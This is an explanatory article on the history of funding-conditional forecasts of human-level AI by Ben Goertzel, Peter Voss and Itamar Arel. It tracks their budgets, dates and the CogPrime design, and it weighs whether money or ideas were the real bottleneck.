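# The forecast that human-level AI was ten years away if someone paid for it

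## What did "ten years away, if funded" mean in the 2000s?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which many writers call human-level AI, is software that can learn and do the broad range of intellectual tasks that people do. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which is built for one task or a few, such as playing chess. In the 2000s and early 2010s, nearly all AI research was on narrow AI. A few researchers who wanted to build AGI, among them Ben Goertzel, Peter Voss and Itamar Arel, said that a focused team could do it in about ten years if someone paid for the work. The sums they named were modest, often a few million dollars a year.

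*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) took its examples of narrow AI from IBM. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but much of it would have had to be reprogrammed before it could work on another problem. Watson, the question-answering system that beat two *Jeopardy* champions in 2011, got a question about Chicago's two airports wrong that any frequent flier could have answered. To use Watson in insurance or call centres, engineers would have had to rewrite a good deal of it, and people would have had to score the relevant data. An AGI, as the paper describes it, would take on new tasks without any reprogramming.

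Researchers agreed less on what would count as human-level AI. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, defined general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything", which is a test of how a system acquires knowledge rather than how much it has. *Implications of Adaptive Artificial General Intelligence, for Legal Rights and Obligations* (Voss, 2006), a lecture from December 2005, compared such learning to a child's, since the system learns as it goes along and grows more capable with experience. Voss remarked that a dictionary contains a lot of knowledge but has no intelligence. Adams and colleagues took a more economic test from Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI, who wrote in 2005 that real human-level AI would mean that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. A system might well pass Voss's test years before it passed Nilsson's, so "AGI in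 ten years" is less definite than it sounds, even setting aside the condition about funding.

### A small field with a new name

AI's founders wanted to build thinking machines. The mainstream turned to special-purpose systems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the general problem had proved so hard, according to the Temple University computer scientist Pei Wang in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction he has kept up to date since. The ten-year promise was already old when Voss and Goertzel took it up. In Voss's harsher account of the retreat, early researchers had promised to crack the problem in five or ten years and had not delivered, with the result that "A.I. has become basically a swear word".

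The name AGI came from a search for a book title. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a volume with the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, turned out to have used the phrase in 1997. The new name still gave offence. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time and now teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, calls it "a pejorative" because it implied that everyone else was working on frivolous things.

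*Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), which came out at the end of 2006, distinguished AGI from ordinary AI research by its explicit focus on "engineering general intelligence in the short term". Because this definition included nearness, someone who expected AGI in the twenty-second century would have been unlikely to join the field. The early dates that several of its members gave are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if those members had come to the question independently.

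The AGI research community was small. About 40 researchers attended the 2006 AGI workshop, by Wang's account, and the field had no regular conference until 2008. Goertzel (2007) estimated that at least 50 of the 2,000 people at an AI conference now wanted to talk about human-level intelligence. He considered this progress because the mainstream conferences had offered no workshops on the subject five years earlier.

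Money was even scarcer, and Voss said he knew of no multi-million-dollar AGI project. Wang's list of AGI projects includes Cyc, a long effort to encode common-sense knowledge as explicit facts and rules, and one of the publications he cites for it has "large-scale investment" in its title. Whether Voss was right therefore depends on whether Cyc counts as an AGI project. But among the people who had adopted the name AGI, budgets were tiny, as Goertzel's and Voss's own companies show.

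Goertzel, a mathematician by training, had founded Webmind, an AI company that grew to more than 120 employees. From 2001 he worked on Novamente, both a company and the AI system it was trying to build. At the start of 2007 he described the system as a spare-time project that had only just acquired three full-time staff, with perhaps 40 per cent of it in place. An open-source successor, OpenCog, followed in 2008, and CogPrime is the design its programmers meant to implement. In the interview *Ben Goertzel* (Nason, 2007), Goertzel said that Novamente supported itself by consulting in data mining, bioinformatics and computational finance, and took whatever other work came up. Its customers, which included the US National Institutes of Health and an Army intelligence command, wanted pattern mining and language analysis, and none of them would pay for a machine that could reflect on itself.

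Voss ran into the same difficulty even with paying customers. He founded Adaptive A.I. Inc. in 2001 to do AGI research and development, and the company finished its first "AGI engine" in 2008. It then began selling software, and its work shifted to customers' particular problems. "Our AGI research was essentially halted," he says in Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*. Sales kept a small AI company alive, but the software it sold was narrow AI, which partly explains why these researchers looked for patrons.

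Itamar Arel, an academic at the University of Tennessee, was developing a learning system that imitated the brain's cortex. The university hosted the 2009 workshop that led to the paper by Adams and colleagues. That same year Arel spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference named after the supposed moment when smarter-than-human minds speed up technological change so much that people can no longer take a meaningful part in it. A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) watched him ask the audience who expected AGI within ten years. About a fifth raised their hands, fewer than Arel had expected. The reporter heard nothing in the talk to show that AGI was close.

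### The parts of the claim

A funding-conditional forecast is a prediction that an outcome, here AGI, will arrive by a certain time if someone provides a stated or implied amount of money. The condition also includes having a team that stays together long enough.

In a talk in early 2007, Goertzel said that computer scientists could quite possibly reach powerful AGI by 2020 "if a concerted effort is made in funding this area", which he said was "really not the case right now". He added that his own Novamente might get there in five years with enough funding and if everything went right. The second forecast is different because it depends on a single design rather than a whole field with many designs in play, and on everything going right, which no funder can guarantee.

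In 2005, Voss told his audience that no fundamental technology remained to be invented and that AGI would come in less than ten years, or even sooner by his own company's projections. He didn't make this forecast conditional on funding, so it can be checked against the date alone. He later added the funding condition, which made it a different kind of claim.

Making the forecast conditional on "enough" money left the amount unspecified. When someone at the 2009 Summit asked Arel how many resources society should devote to AGI, a reporter summarized his answer as "lots". Goertzel did eventually draw up a budget, and it is much easier to hold someone to a condition that includes a figure.

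It is also unclear when the ten years begin. If they begin only when funding arrives, the forecast cannot expire while the work is unfunded. Goertzel's talks suggest instead that the ten years had already begun. In 2006 he gave one called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* includes a later title, "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity—If We Really, Really Try". The New Atlantis reported that in 2009 he told the Summit he had seven years left. Such a countdown makes sense if the work is already under way, or if the date holds whatever happens, but it makes little sense if everyone is still waiting for funding. The titles are half in jest, so they are weak evidence. Still, if the countdown began in 2006, the forecast expired in 2016, though the ten years may never have begun if they depended on funding.

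The best-known date of the period came from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who put the Singularity at 2045. Goertzel saw no conflict between that date and his own ten years. He was estimating how fast things could go with ample funding, and he took Kurzweil to be estimating what was most likely to happen, which has to allow for the chance that nobody pays.

Simple arithmetic supports his point. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher gives AGI a 70 per cent chance within ten years if the money comes and a 2 per cent chance if it does not, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it comes. The overall chance is then 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.02, or just under 9 per cent. That researcher can sincerely say "ten years, if funded" and still expect AGI much later.

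The two men were closer on AGI than this suggests, though further apart in other respects. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI was 2029, not 2045, so the gap between their forecasts was nearer to one decade than three. He expected a machine to pass a valid Turing test that year by holding its own as a human in conversation, and Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions* quotes him calling 2029 "the consistent date I've predicted".

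Kurzweil and Goertzel differed more on causes. Kurzweil arrived at 2045 largely by extrapolating from hardware, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his 2005 book. If the price of computation sets the pace, spending a few million dollars a year on programmers will not bring human-level AI decades closer. Goertzel's early date depended on method as well as funding. In his 2007 talk, he guessed that researchers who took their lead from the brain would need until about 2040, because neuroscientists understood so little of higher cognition, while those who designed a mind directly with computer science could be much quicker, at a higher risk of failing altogether.

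### Forecast, plan or appeal

A researcher who says "ten years, if someone pays" may be making a forecast, laying out a project plan or asking for money, and listeners should judge each differently.

If the claim is a forecast, it should come with a rough probability, and it is wrong if the money comes, the team stays together and AGI does not arrive within ten years. If it is a plan, it is a schedule for building a particular thing, and software schedules slip. Goertzel himself observed that Microsoft could not tell how long its next version of Windows would take. A plan that needed fifteen years instead of ten might still have been excellent, even though the ten-year forecast would have been wrong. If the claim is an appeal, it succeeds when somebody provides the money. A near deadline and a small budget both make that more likely, so the speaker has a motive to understate both, perhaps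 without noticing.

Goertzel's answers to Nason in October 2007 mix all of these. He said a Singularity by 2020 "should be patently achievable, if we put a concerted focus on it ...". The steps were to build the system, place it in an online virtual world, and give the human residents reasons to teach it. He intended to go ahead, "assuming funding holds up". But he also said that he was not calling any of this inevitable and that he saw no good reason why things could not go that way, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast. He had chosen the year 2020 loosely, telling an audience a few months earlier that he was taking it "not quite out of a hat" and that it had a nice ring to it.

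The forecast was more than salesmanship. Goertzel had been theorising and prototyping for about two decades by then, much of that time on very little money, and people do not usually do that for an idea they doubt. But his sincerity is not evidence that he was right about what was missing.

The funding-conditional forecast assumes that money for a concentrated team was the bottleneck, the input whose shortage held progress back most, ahead of new ideas and compute (the amount of calculation available). Its own advocates did not always describe funding that way. Goertzel told Nason that most past AGI projects had failed "for purely conceptual reasons, not because of insufficient hardware or lack of funding". He still asked for funding because he believed that his team, alone as far as he knew, had the right design. If the design was wrong, more money would have paid for another conceptual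 failure. Adams and colleagues, a group that included both Goertzel and Arel, wrote that the greatest impediment, apart from the technical and theoretical problems, was that researchers had no common framework for working together and comparing results.

Was a lack of money for a focused team the main obstacle to human-level AI? And can anyone test the forecast if that money may never have come?

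## Who made the forecast, and how much money did they ask for?

Ben Goertzel made most of these forecasts and supplied nearly all of the figures. Itamar Arel gave both a date and a sum, and Peter Voss gave a date but no specific sum.

The series starts with a talk that Goertzel gave in 2006, "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". Early the next year he made the forecast depend on money, predicting powerful AGI in 2020 if the field was well funded, or in five years if Novamente was. His software then controlled a humanoid figure in a simulated world. Goertzel said that the figure walked a bit awkwardly and that his team was mostly working on very simple things, such as playing fetch, or hiding an object to see whether the system remembered that it still existed, as psychologists do with infants. Getting from there to powerful AGI in five years would have been extraordinarily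 quick, even with unlimited money.

In April 2007, a blogger writing in Futurismic's *The AI Manhattan Project* reported Goertzel's claim that a larger effort, like the one that built the atomic bomb, could produce general AI in less than a decade. The blogger added that Goertzel "probably has a vested interest" in saying so.

By 2008 Goertzel thought he needed less money. In an online discussion that year he said it was reasonably likely that his OpenCog design could lead to human-level AGI in 3 to 10 years. He thought $10 million a year for a decade would be ample to find out whether the design was good enough, and that with care and some luck $1.5 million a year might bring remarkable results within three years. If his estimate was off by a factor of five, making it 15 to 50 years, he would still consider the work about equally worthwhile. Only a factor of ten would make him seriously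 consider a different approach. He was judging whether to continue the work, and an error of even a factor of five would be disastrous for anyone relying on the date.

In a 2009 interview he was more precise, and put the chance of human-level AI within ten years at 80 per cent with about $3 million a year. With funding as it then stood, he put the chance at 70 per cent within twenty years. On those numbers, the money would bring human-level AI forward by roughly a decade but would not determine whether it arrived at all. The second estimate runs to 2029 and does not depend on the $3 million a year, so the lack of that money would not excuse a miss.

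He also regularly brought up the need for money in his public talks. He ended his talk at that year's Singularity Summit by telling the audience that they could help usher in the Singularity with money and C++ programmers, according to a reporter for The New Atlantis.

In an October 2009 interview, Arel forecast a "baby" AGI in three to five years and human-level AI in ten, for about $10 million. If that was the total cost, it was a third of what Goertzel's $3 million a year would come to over a decade. In 2005, Voss had expected AGI in less than ten years, without making his forecast depend on money. He later said that it could come within a decade given sufficient funding.

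### The budget of October 2010

In October 2010 Goertzel had just finished a 900-page manuscript on CogPrime, and he wrote on his blog about what the design would cost to build. AGI enthusiasts often asked him whether fast progress would take a full Manhattan Project or something smaller. He proposed a minimal team of 33 people.

About ten people, mostly very good programmers who also understood the theory, would work on the AI itself. Five would make the software run efficiently across a network of machines, five would handle robotics and five would build the virtual world. A system administrator, two software testers, a project manager and someone to maintain the documentation would bring the total to 30. Goertzel, his long-time collaborator Cassio Pennachin and a business manager would bring it to 33.

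At an average of $130,000 a year, including overheads, the salaries come to $4.29 million a year, which he rounded to $4.3 million. Hardware and a nice office brought the total to a round $5 million a year, or $25 million over the five years he assumed.

He based the $130,000 on an American city with a reasonable technology industry and cheaper housing than Silicon Valley. He wanted experienced people, many of whom had families and mortgages, and thought hiring programmers fresh out of college would be a false economy. The same project would cost about $35 million in Silicon Valley. Moving it to Brazil or China would cut the cost only to about $13 million, because Americans who moved would still have expenses at home. If he hired more of the team locally, he could manage on $10 million, or $2 million a year.

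For this money he promised an "AGI toddler", a system with roughly the general intelligence of a three-year-old, which his team would then teach, study and build on. His "bet" was that this would take five years, though it might take three, or seven or eight. Even if it took longer than five, he expected progress after three to five years to be dramatic enough to persuade somebody to keep funding it.

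So the $25 million didn't cover an adult-level AI, though some readers at the time thought it did. One joked under the post that he was glad to learn that God would cost only about $4.3 million and three years of work. Goertzel replied that the $4.3 million was per year and would produce an AI toddler after three to seven years. He added that getting from the toddler to an AGI that could win a Nobel Prize might not take very much longer, but he gave no budget for that part. His post had contributed to the confusion by describing $10 million or $25 million as enough to go "basically full-speed-ahead toward" human-level AGI.

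The budget came with a staffing condition. In the same exchange, Goertzel estimated that at least half the team should already have worked on OpenCog or Novamente, because otherwise too much time would go into learning the system. Hiring 33 excellent people who were all new to it would therefore not have tested the plan as he intended.

Goertzel had already spoken to a fair number of potential funders. Many were interested, he wrote, and would have paid if they had been confident that the project would succeed. But Kurzweil had predicted in his book that human-level AI would arrive in 2029, so investors who read it would probably start worrying about it around 2025. Goertzel concluded that, unless he got lucky, he needed a demonstration striking enough to change their minds, an "AGI Sputnik", but he needed the money to build it.

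### From $3 million to $80 million

In 2011 the OpenCog project published a schedule running to 2023, which fits poorly with the idea that everything depended on a new funder. Its developers expected to give video-game characters "toddler-level" intelligence in 2011 and 2012 and to have a complete, integrated early version of the mind by 2014. By 2018, they expected an artificial scientist to be running a small molecular biology laboratory on its own, designing the experiments and writing up the results in English. Human-level AGI would follow in 2019 to 2021, and advanced self-improvement by 2023.

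The developers said this balanced ambition and realism for a project with a complicated mixture of funding. They warned that the dates could slip badly if the design turned out to be profoundly wrong. They wrote that more money could speed things up "somewhat", but they had not put much effort into working out by how much. That is a surprising gap, because a forecast that depends on funding implies an estimate of this effect. OpenCog's *Roadmap*, a companion plan for the first two years, was more specific about money. OpenCog expected to reach most of the plan's milestones with existing funds, but some in computer vision and language processing depended on a fundraising drive that year.

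Also in 2011, Goertzel and Gino Yu of Hong Kong Polytechnic University drafted a much cheaper version of the 2010 budget, *OpenCog AGI Toddler Project*, in which they asked for $3 million over four years. About 15 full-time staff would start in January 2012 and finish in 2015 with a system that had the rough general intelligence of a child of three or four and could control both virtual characters and small humanoid robots. They marked the document as a rough draft, not yet for distribution. The US Justice Department has since released it, along with the roadmap and some later proposals, among its files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. These papers don't show how much, if anything, Goertzel was paid.

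The project was so cheap mainly because the salaries were low. Of the $750,000 a year, $575,000 was for staff, including pensions and health insurance. New developers would earn $25,000 a year, a software tester $15,000 and an administrative assistant $10,000. Another $50,000 was for computing hardware and $20,000 for robots.

In return, the draft promised yearly milestones. By the end of 2012 the system would hold simple English conversations about what it saw, and would build things like a bridge or a hiding place out of virtual blocks to achieve its goals. In 2013 it would form new concepts when it met something unfamiliar. In 2014 it would work out what to do with an object it had only read about. By the end of 2015 it would learn games like tag or hide-and-seek from watching and talking, and its robot would have left the playroom and be moving around an office.

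Goertzel and Yu admitted that an AGI toddler would have no particular practical value in itself. They wanted it to be the "Sputnik of AGI", a demonstration that would persuade companies and governments to pay for the rest of the work. They guessed that a system with an ordinary person's common sense and various superhuman skills might arrive around 2023. The $3 million therefore covered only the first four of about twelve years, and the proposal depended on much larger sums from people who had not yet seen the demonstration.

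The draft also shows that the forecasters worked closely together. Arel was one of its four scientific advisers, and DeSTIN, the software that was to handle the system's sight and movement, was originally his, so his optimism and Goertzel's should not count as separate pieces of evidence.

In February 2013, Goertzel approached Epstein's foundation about a narrower project, described in *Creating Robots with Toddler-Level Intelligence Using the OpenCog AGI Architecture* (Goertzel, 2013). That December, in *Jeffrey Epstein IV Foundation AGI Initiative R&D Funding Proposal* (Goertzel, 2013), he asked for $80 million, the largest request of the series, to employ 80 scientists and engineers for eight years, and this time he promised an adult mind.

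The first five years were for building the system. It would pass an intelligence test for three-year-olds, set in a game world, by the end of the third year and one for five-year-olds by the end of the fifth. By then it would also analyse genetic data, write simple programs and prove theorems. Goertzel thought the remaining step to adulthood was smaller and set aside three years for it, mostly for teaching. In the sixth year the system would talk like a seven-year-old and go out into the city streets, at first with human help. By the eighth it would score well on an ordinary adult IQ test, hold adult conversations, do biology at the level of a graduate student and modify parts of its own software.

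Goertzel rightly called his cost estimate crude and preliminary. He put the first phase at about $9 million a year in one place and the running cost at $11 million a year in another. Most of the cost was staff, at an average of $100,000 each. He also offered a cheaper option, at $2.5 million to $3 million a year, in which perhaps 15 experts would work in the United States and iCog Labs, an AI firm in Addis Ababa, would do most of the remaining work.

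In an interview that same year, he said he expected human-level AI by 2025 as long as OpenCog or a comparable project received funding. That condition is far easier to meet than an $80 million budget for OpenCog itself.

The last request in the released papers is *Project PrimeAGI*, an undated pitch to investors by Goertzel's team. It mentions the billion dollars committed to OpenAI, so it must date from late 2015 or later. The team asked for $6 million for a three-year phase with about 20 technical staff, the first of three phases leading to human-level AGI "by 2025 to 2030".

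### What moved and what did not

Here are the statements up to that point, in order:

| When | Who | Money | Team | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Goertzel | "if we really, really try" | not specified | positive Singularity | 2016 |
| Early 2007 | Goertzel | concerted funding for the field | not specified | powerful AGI | 2020 |
| Early 2007 | Goertzel | "enough funding" | Novamente | powerful AGI | about 2012 |
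| 2008 | Goertzel | $1.5 million to $10 million a year | OpenCog | human-level AGI | 3 to 10 years |
| 2009 | Goertzel | about $3 million a year | not specified | human-level AI, 80 per cent likely | 2019 |
| 2009 | Goertzel | existing funding | not specified | human-level AI, 70 per cent likely | 2029 |
| October 2009 | Arel | about $10 million | not specified | "baby" AGI, then human level | 2012 to 2014, then 2019 |
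| After 2005 | Voss | "sufficient" | not specified | human-level AI | within a decade |
| October 2010 | Goertzel | $25 million over 5 years | 33 | AGI toddler | 5 years, perhaps 3 to 8 |
| 2011 | OpenCog | mixed sources | existing project | human-level AGI | 2019 to 2021 |
| About 2011 | Goertzel and Yu | $3 million over 4 years | about 15 | AGI toddler | 2015 |
| 2013 | Goertzel | some funding for OpenCog or a comparable project | not specified | human-level AI | 2025 |
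| December 2013 | Goertzel | $80 million over 8 years | 80 | child level, then adult level | 5 years, then 8 |
| About 2016 | *Project PrimeAGI* | $6 million over 3 years, first phase only | about 20 | conversing robot head, then human-level AGI | 3 years, then 2025 to 2030 |

The totals differ partly because wages do. The budgets work out to about $150,000 per person per year in 2010 and $50,000 in the Hong Kong draft. But Goertzel also changed his estimate of the work involved. He allowed 165 person-years for a toddler-level AI in 2010 and 60 in 2011. The first phase of the December 2013 plan, which ended with an AI at the level of a three- to five-year-old, comes to about 400 person-years if fully staffed. That phase included genetics and theorem proving, so the comparison is not exact. Still, his estimates for much the same milestone varied nearly sevenfold in about three years, which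 suggests that he did not know how much work it would take.

The annual cost of his cheaper options was steadier. It was about $3 million in 2009, $2 million in the cheapest version of the 2010 budget, $2.5 million to $3 million for the Ethiopian option in 2013, and $2 million in the later pitch. It was less than $2 million in the Hong Kong draft.

The promised result changed more than the price did. Until 2009, Goertzel attached his dates to powerful or human-level AGI. From 2010, he usually asked for money to build an AGI with a toddler's abilities, leaving the adult version for later and for other funders. The part of the plan he offered to funders had changed, but the technical approach was not new, since he was already talking in 2007 about an artificial baby that would learn from experience. *Project PrimeAGI* made the first step smaller again. It proposed a robot head that could hold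 a simple conversation and show real understanding of itself and its surroundings, with reasoning broadly like a young child's, and compared it to the V2 rocket. The "Sputnik", which $3 million was supposed to buy in 2011, was now the second phase.

The predicted date for human-level AI moved back roughly as fast as time passed. It was ten years away in 2006, twelve years away in the 2013 interview, and between about nine and fourteen years away in the later pitch. Goertzel could answer that the ten years restarted each time because nobody had paid. But dates also slipped for work that didn't need a $25 million patron. His project drew up its 2011 roadmap for the funding it expected to have, and planned to finish toddler-level game characters by the end of 2012. In February 2013, he was looking for money to create toddler-level intelligence in robots. This slip is weak evidence, because robots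 are harder than game characters and some of the early milestones depended on the fundraising drive.

The estimate of how much of the system was complete hardly changed between 2007 and 2011. In early 2007 Goertzel thought that the Novamente system was maybe 40 per cent complete. In October 2010 he estimated that his team had implemented maybe 40 per cent of CogPrime, and the 2011 draft again gives roughly 40 per cent. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the team reworked parts of the Novamente code into OpenCog in 2008 and the design kept developing. Goertzel's explanation in 2010 was that paying customers had largely determined which parts got built. If he was right, the unchanged figure is evidence that the project needed money. But the figure could also have stayed the same because the unfinished part grew each time the designers understood the problem better.

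### The latest versions

Goertzel's more recent forecasts give shorter timelines and no longer depend on someone funding his project. Before a 2024 conference in Panama, he told the journalist John Koetsier that AGI was three to eight years away (*AGI in 3 to 8 years*). In TechRadar's *Well the end of aging and death wouldn't be bad*, he said three to five years. In Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI* (2026), he wrote that a breakthrough to human-level AGI during 2026 was possible but not probable.

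Goertzel gave 2029 as his date for human-level AI in a 2026 debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira. He recalled that he was already "with" Kurzweil "on the 2029 thing" when Kurzweil's book came out in 2005, according to Shapira's transcript, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. His estimate of 70 per cent for 2029 at existing funding fits this, though a recollection from twenty years later is not strong evidence.

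Around May 2026 Goertzel was recruiting again, for a new organisation called OpenBGI (BGI stands for beneficial general intelligence). In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, he wrote that human-level AGI could emerge in as little as 12 to 18 months but could easily take 36 to 48, a range from about mid-2027 to mid-2030. He asked for experienced executives, researchers and investors with "meaningful capital", but he named no sum and did not make the date conditional on getting the money. He now wanted funding to make the first AGI open and beneficial, rather than to make AGI happen any time soon, as he had in 2010.

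Voss has kept to the older form of the claim. He wrote *The Secret is Out*, an undated post, just over a year after his company returned to pure AGI development in late 2024. He described a team of 12 and said that about 50 more people could take the work to full adult-level AGI in 18 to 24 months. By this he meant a system on a single off-the-shelf computer that could teach itself any cognitive task that a smart, educated remote worker could learn. He gave no budget. Even at $200,000 a year each, 50 people would cost $20 million over two years, less than Goertzel wanted in 2010 for a toddler-level AI.

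Voss also reported that his system had reached the language and reasoning of a child of three or four, with less than ten person-years of work. That would match the AGI toddler in those two respects, with about a sixth of the labour in Goertzel's cheapest plan. He said his team checks each stage with its own benchmarks and standard cognitive tests, but he published no scores with the claim. He expected no fundamental theoretical or technical problems, only engineering that more people could finish. He had told his audience something similar in 2005. The 18 to 24 months would begin once he had the extra staff, and he was still looking for a partner.

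## Why did they think focus was missing, and not ideas?

Voss told his audience in 2005 that only engineering remained. If so, the obvious next step was to hire more engineers. Goertzel and Arel reasoned similarly. They argued that slow progress didn't show the problem was especially hard, because hardly anyone had worked on general intelligence as a whole. They thought computers were already fast enough and the main techniques already existed. Goertzel had a design for combining those techniques, and they thought a small team could build it and would do better if its members expected to succeed. If they were right about all of this, the main thing missing may have been a few million dollars a year.

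### Neglect or difficulty

A lack of progress is evidence that a problem is hard only if people have seriously tried to solve it. In 2006, hardly anyone had seriously tried to build AGI. That year's workshop had about 40 people, and Goertzel was still working on his own system in his spare time. Voss was still making this argument years later. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanovic (2023) acknowledged that a few large organisations, above all DeepMind, had "nominally" been working on AGI, but they still considered focused AGI work poorly funded.

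Goertzel distinguished money from focus. In 2007 he gave a talk on AGI to researchers at Google, whose co-founder Larry Page had said that AI could be a reality in a few years. Goertzel called this exciting rhetoric, but in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (2007) he doubted that the company was building an AGI. Google had vastly more money than Novamente. If he was right, a rich company could employ many AI researchers without having an AGI project.

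The weak point in the argument is the reason for the neglect. By Wang's account, mainstream researchers left the general problem partly because it had proved so hard, so the neglect is some evidence of difficulty. Goertzel and Yu also accepted that early researchers had tried, but thought they had lacked powerful computers, good software tools and "sufficient knowledge of cognition". The last of these is a shortage of ideas, so the neglect argument holds only if somebody had since acquired the missing knowledge.

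Richard Loosemore, who had presented a paper at the 2006 workshop, used the same argument to support a different approach. He told an AGI mailing list that progress had been slow because of the researchers, not because the problem was intrinsically hard. AI researchers were mathematicians at heart, he wrote, and had an "almost theological aversion" to learning the large amount of cognitive science that the job required. He thought his own approach might produce human-level AGI in the coming decade, but that Novamente shared the other researchers' fault. Since the neglect of AGI could support two incompatible approaches equally well, it meant only that nobody knew how hard the problem was, and was no reason to fund either approach in particular.

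The neural network pioneer Paul Werbos did treat the past rate of progress as a guide. In August 2012 he described one important advance as the first of about a dozen new steps towards an AGI as powerful as a mouse's brain. Judging by the previous 40 years, and leaving hardware aside, he put the chance of getting there by 2100 at somewhat under half. AI has since progressed so quickly that his estimate looks far too pessimistic. Goertzel was right that the past rate was a poor guide, although that doesn't mean ten years would have been enough.

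Some people outside the AGI community also thought that AI had lost its way. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence Is Lost in the Woods* predicted that the field would move forward again once it refocused on "the mechanisms (or algorithms) of thought". This is a complaint about focus, but the remedy is to find out how thinking works, which a funder can't assume will take five years.

### Arel's two ingredients

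Arel listed the fewest ingredients: deep learning for perception and reinforcement learning for action. He called for focused engineering rather than a breakthrough.

Deep learning uses a stack of layers. The lowest layer finds small regularities in the raw input, such as edges in an image. Each higher layer finds patterns in the output of the one below, until the top layer describes the scene in a few useful terms. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards for some of them, and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn more.

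Deep learning and reinforcement learning work well together. Reinforcement learning does poorly on raw camera images because the program almost never sees the same image twice. If deep learning first reduces the image to something like "cup on table, within reach", the program can use what it learned the last time it saw a cup. Arel's DeSTIN software combined the two in this way, using a hierarchy of networks to track patterns in space and time, and rewards to guide its actions.

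A blogger who read Arel's October 2009 interview was glad to see bright young researchers trying new approaches, but found "an almost surreal optimism" in his ten-year forecast (*The Impossible Optimism of the Quest for AGI*, 2009). Both general methods Arel named became central to AI, but in 2009 researchers had yet to invent the particular versions that would work. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, dates from 2017.

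Shane Legg was more cautious that year, though he saw similar ingredients in the brain. He thought the brain looked like "a fairly sensible looking AGI design", with a hierarchy for perception, and that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle. But *Another prediction for human level AI* (2009) quotes him as saying that the main question was "whether we can find the right algorithms", which is a question about ideas.

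The case for funding was somewhat weak here, because a single 2009 interview included the claims that the ideas already existed and that software and algorithms were the main problem. Both can be true if the ideas existed as outlines and nobody had yet turned them into programs that worked on a large scale. But turning an outline into a working algorithm is usually research, which is much harder to schedule than ordinary programming.

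The economist Robin Hanson, who had earlier spent about ten years as an AI researcher, thought a great many ideas were missing. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998) quoted his argument in *Singularity* in order to dispute it. Hanson wrote that if most progress in AI came from half a dozen big insights, someone could put them all on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since that is plainly not so, he concluded that AI depends on lots of little insights that take years to accumulate. *An AI New Timer*, a discussion on Hanson's blog, describes an "old-timer" with the same view, who worries less about computing power than about how slowly small innovations come and how many seem necessary. One reply was that there must be deep keys to intelligence, because humans had suddenly gained a huge advantage over other animals, using brains that had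 never evolved to invent guns or space shuttles.

Neither view is encouraging for a 33-person project. If Hanson was right, the team would have had to come up with small insights much faster than the whole field was. If there were deep keys that nobody had found, paying more programmers wouldn't produce them on schedule. Focus could be the bottleneck only if researchers already had most of the ideas they needed and just had to put them together, which is what Goertzel thought.

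### CogPrime and cognitive synergy

Goertzel had been refining the same basic design since about 1996. In 2010 he wrote that he sincerely believed he had "a recipe for creating a human-level thinking machine". CogPrime has a separate form of memory for each kind of knowledge and a method suited to each. In simplified form, its main parts were:

| Kind of memory | What the system stores | What works on it |
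|---|---|---|
| Facts and beliefs | A network of concepts and relations, each with a probability and a level of confidence | Probabilistic Logic Networks, a system for reasoning with uncertain facts |
| Skills | Small programs in the form of trees | MOSES, which evolves better programs from earlier attempts |
| Attention | Two importance scores for each item, one for processor time and one for memory space | Economic Attention Networks, which share out both using ideas from economics and neural networks |
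| Episodes | Scenes the system remembers or imagines | A simulated world inside the system |
| Perception | Separate structures for each sense | DeSTIN |
| Goals | Top-level goals and the subgoals under them | A process that breaks goals into smaller ones |

Other processes blend or alter old concepts to form new ones, or scan the system's memory for patterns and save them as new knowledge. The methods share a store called the Atomspace, so each can use the others' results.

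Goertzel and Yu admitted that none of these methods could handle large problems alone, because the number of possibilities grows too quickly for a program to search them all (a combinatorial explosion). Their answer was "cognitive synergy", in which the other methods are supposed to help when one begins to run into this problem.

Suppose a robot is building a bridge out of blocks and has a choice of 10 actions at each of 12 steps. There are 10<sup>12</sup>, or a trillion, possible sequences, and MOSES can't try them all. If the reasoning system can work out that only three actions make sense at each step, 3<sup>12</sup> sequences remain, or about 530,000. The reasoning system also has too many possible chains of inference to follow, so it uses the attention scores to decide which facts to consider first. A quick run in the simulated world might show that a tower will fall over, so the system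 doesn't need to reason it out.

This works only if the methods get stuck in different places. In the example, the reasoning system also has to search, to find which three actions make sense. If that search grows too large on the same problems where MOSES gets stuck, neither program can help the other. Researchers could test the claim by giving the methods larger and larger problems, separately and together, and measuring whether the combined system slows down less.

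Goertzel and Yu supported cognitive synergy by analogy, writing that the human brain seemed likely to follow a similar principle. They could also point to work for the US National Institutes of Health, in which their reasoning and language software together generated biological hypotheses from the abstracts of research papers. This showed that two of the parts could cooperate on one narrow job, but not that they could help each other with problems that neither could solve alone.

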